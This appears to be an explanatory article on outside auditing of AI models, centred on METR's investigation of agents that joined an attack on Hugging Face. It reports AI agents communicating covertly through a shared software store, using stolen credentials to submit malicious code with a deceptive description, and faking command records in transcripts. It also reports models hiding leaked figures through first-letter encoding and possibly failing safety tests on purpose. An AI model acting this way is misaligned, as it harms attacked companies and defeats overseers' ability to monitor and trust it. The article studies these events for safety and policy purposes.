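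Monitors given only a model's actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra hid information less subtly. In a test where both models leaked confidential figures, Astra usually put them in conspicuous comments in a web page's code, while Sol used subtler methods such as the first letters of words. The monitors' better performance on Astra may not carry over to future models, since one could be as quiet as Astra and as subtle as Sol.

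Auditors can also learn little about a model's motives from its actions. If a model does badly on a safety test, its actions may look the same whether it made an honest mistake or failed on purpose. Without a chain of thought to read, an auditor would have to examine the model's activations, and the tools for interpreting those are still unreliable.

Auditors also lose their easiest way to measure whether a model knows it is being tested, which is to read its chain of thought. Apollo Research, an outside firm, found that Astra's chain of thought mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at one setting, up from 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. If a later model mentions tests less often, auditors will not know whether it notices fewer of them or just writes less.

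OpenAI also tried to estimate how Astra would behave in ordinary use by replaying 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misconduct, compared with 73 of Sol's. It flagged none for the most severe kind, so by the rule of three, the rate of such flags on similar tasks is below about 1 in 18,000. This limit covers only what the monitor flags, and misconduct it cannot recognise could be more common. Since releasing Astra, OpenAI has run similar monitoring whenever outside customers use the model with tools.

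According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped processing, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly. OpenAI is quite confident that Astra's design does not explain the model's greater control over its reasoning. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried mainly that other companies might follow and extend the technique until models do all their reasoning out of sight. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

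### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Even when models write out their reasoning, auditors may have too much of it to read. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking problems, many of which were impossible to solve as intended. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared software store, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

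METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how outsiders tried to work out what had happened. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens.

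If the average transcript was three million tokens, three people reading ten hours a day for six days could finish about one. One person would need about 100 working years to read the whole set. AI agents could process it in ten minutes at 400 million tokens a minute, the highest rate OpenAI allowed.

The investigators therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents looked for patterns, selected short passages for people to inspect, and often managed teams of other agents. They produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. At 500 words a page, one person would need 35 hours to read 1,000 pages. The investigators checked what they could, but METR says they had to defer substantially to the agents.

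Some of the agents' errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One such agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

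GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, because it had taken part in the attack and made up about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, though nobody could have done the work by hand in six days.

To estimate how complete their transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent's action that had posted each one. They concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. This method measures completeness well, but it does not measure how much of the records anyone has understood.

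In at least 96 transcripts, agents had also faked the record of a command, so the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. But the AI classifier that searched for them missed some known cases, and a more skilful fake would be harder to find.

The investigators gave much less attention to other material, including about 18.8 million further entries in the software store and some files that agents had exchanged through outside services. They checked the entries only by sampling, with help from an OpenAI researcher. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded similar message boards dating back to May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

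### What outside auditors are allowed to see

The findings above required three of the kinds of access that Casper and colleagues distinguish. Black-box access is enough to ask Astra questions about virology. Finding unstated awareness in Claude took white-box access, because the researchers had to read activations. Confirming why Claude answered in Russian also required the training data, which is part of outside-the-box access.

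Developers can grant intermediate access, such as a chain of thought that ordinary users can't see or a version of the model without refusals. The table shows the access OpenAI gave four outside groups.

| Auditor | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Versions from before release, including a helpful-only one | Examined biology only |
| UK AISI | Astra's unedited reasoning | Too little time to test monitoring of longer tasks |
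| Apollo Research | A nearly final version for three days | Saw the reasoning on only two of them |
| METR | Transcripts, messages and interviews with staff | Could not question the main model in the attack |

Ordinary customers see at most summaries of Astra's reasoning. In UK AISI's tests, up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated hacking tasks. An auditor who relied on them would have less information about the model's reasons than the developer's monitor receives.

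Access also affects what an auditor concludes. On its first visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had joined the attack. METR says the additional data led it to expand and revise its report significantly.

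OpenAI could have refused METR's investigation. METR took no payment, but OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report and limited the number of direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its drafting and editing decisions. One reader, commenting on the report's LessWrong page, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive". The reader suggested a law requiring companies to submit to investigations after serious incidents and to give investigators access like that of the US agency that investigates air crashes.

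METR has called for broader investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, much longer than outsiders have usually had.

The law so far gives outside auditors few rights of their own. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but does not require developers to use any. The European Union's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

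The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. A summary might reveal that a model had learned from translated conversations, but it would not identify the faulty examples that made Claude answer in Russian. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act asks developers of the most capable models to give independent evaluators adequate access. The code allows exceptions, such as when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

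Some developers have also promised more access than the law requires. Such promises can help quickly, as when OpenAI invited METR back twice within three weeks. But the developer still decides which records an auditor sees and when the investigation ends, unless a law or contract requires otherwise.
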